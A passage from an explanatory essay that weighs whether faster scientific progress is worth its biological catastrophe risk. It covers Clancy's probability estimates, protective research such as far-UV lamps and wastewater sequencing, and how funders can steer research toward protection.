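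Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument has a limit, because some danger comes from the experiments themselves. Moving the same experiments to an earlier date leaves the total danger unchanged, but acceleration makes things worse if doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger, for example because laboratories cut corners. In a 2024 version, they also made an exception for extreme failures of policy. This is theory, and nobody has measured whether the present pace is above or below the safest one.

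Faster science might instead make each year of the time of perils less deadly without ending the period sooner. Clancy found that the improvement would have to be large. If the yearly chance of leaving the period is 2%, it lasts 50 years on average, so one more year adds 2% to the total exposure. An extra year of science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to break even. By comparison, a year of science cuts the yearly risk of death from ordinary causes by about 0.26%.

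It may also be too late for slower science to delay the danger. The crucial discoveries may already be in published papers, which amateurs could use once AI can guide them. In that case, slowing science would reduce health and income without preventing any harm. Clancy again puts the chance of this at half.

He multiplies a 25% chance that the experts are right, a 50% chance that it isn't too late and a 50% chance that racing ahead fails, which gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He is therefore confident that faster science is good, though he declines to multiply the 6% by the size of the loss.

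Doing so shows how much the result depends on the value of the future. A 6% chance of a 1-in-4,375 risk comes to about 1 in 70,000. By the table above, science is then slightly beneficial on net at a δ of 0.2% and harmful on net at 0.1%. This leaves out the cases, just as likely on Clancy's odds, in which racing ahead succeeds and lowers the risk. Those cases could cancel much of the harm, so the calculation gives no firm answer at a low δ.

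### Steering research toward protection

Clancy proposes treating speed and safety as separate goals with separate budgets. He compares this with climate policy, where most governments subsidise clean energy instead of trying to shrink the economy. A funder can support faster science in general, turn down the rare project with an extreme downside, and pay other researchers to reduce the danger.

Protective research includes work on lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light, and on sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater, which can reveal a new pathogen that nobody was looking for. Both would also help against natural pandemics, so the money isn't wasted if no one ever builds a virus. Von Neumann's warning applies here too, since a safe field may not stay safe for long. But a few years' lead over weapons could be enough time to install the defences.

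Governments can also steer research by restricting it. In 2017, the US government lifted its ban on funding certain experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and it reinstated the ban in May 2025.

Steering research matters most for donors who seek leverage. Clancy illustrates this with invented numbers. If $1 billion a year could make the world's science 10% more effective, the effect would be like adding $36 billion of science, and each donated dollar would produce about 2,500 units, well above Coefficient Giving's bar. If the value of science were negative, the same leverage would multiply the harm.

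Coefficient Giving funds *metascience*, the search for better ways to fund and conduct science, and now spends about 20% of that money on work that also helps biosecurity. Berger and Oehlsen believe this is enough to make the whole portfolio reduce biological risk. For that to be true, each protective dollar must lower the risk by more than four times as much as each remaining dollar raises it. This is plausible, because general science funding affects pathogens only indirectly, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Higher risk forecasts, like those of the biosecurity team, don't by themselves change the four-to-one ratio, but they mean that a mistaken judgement would do more harm.
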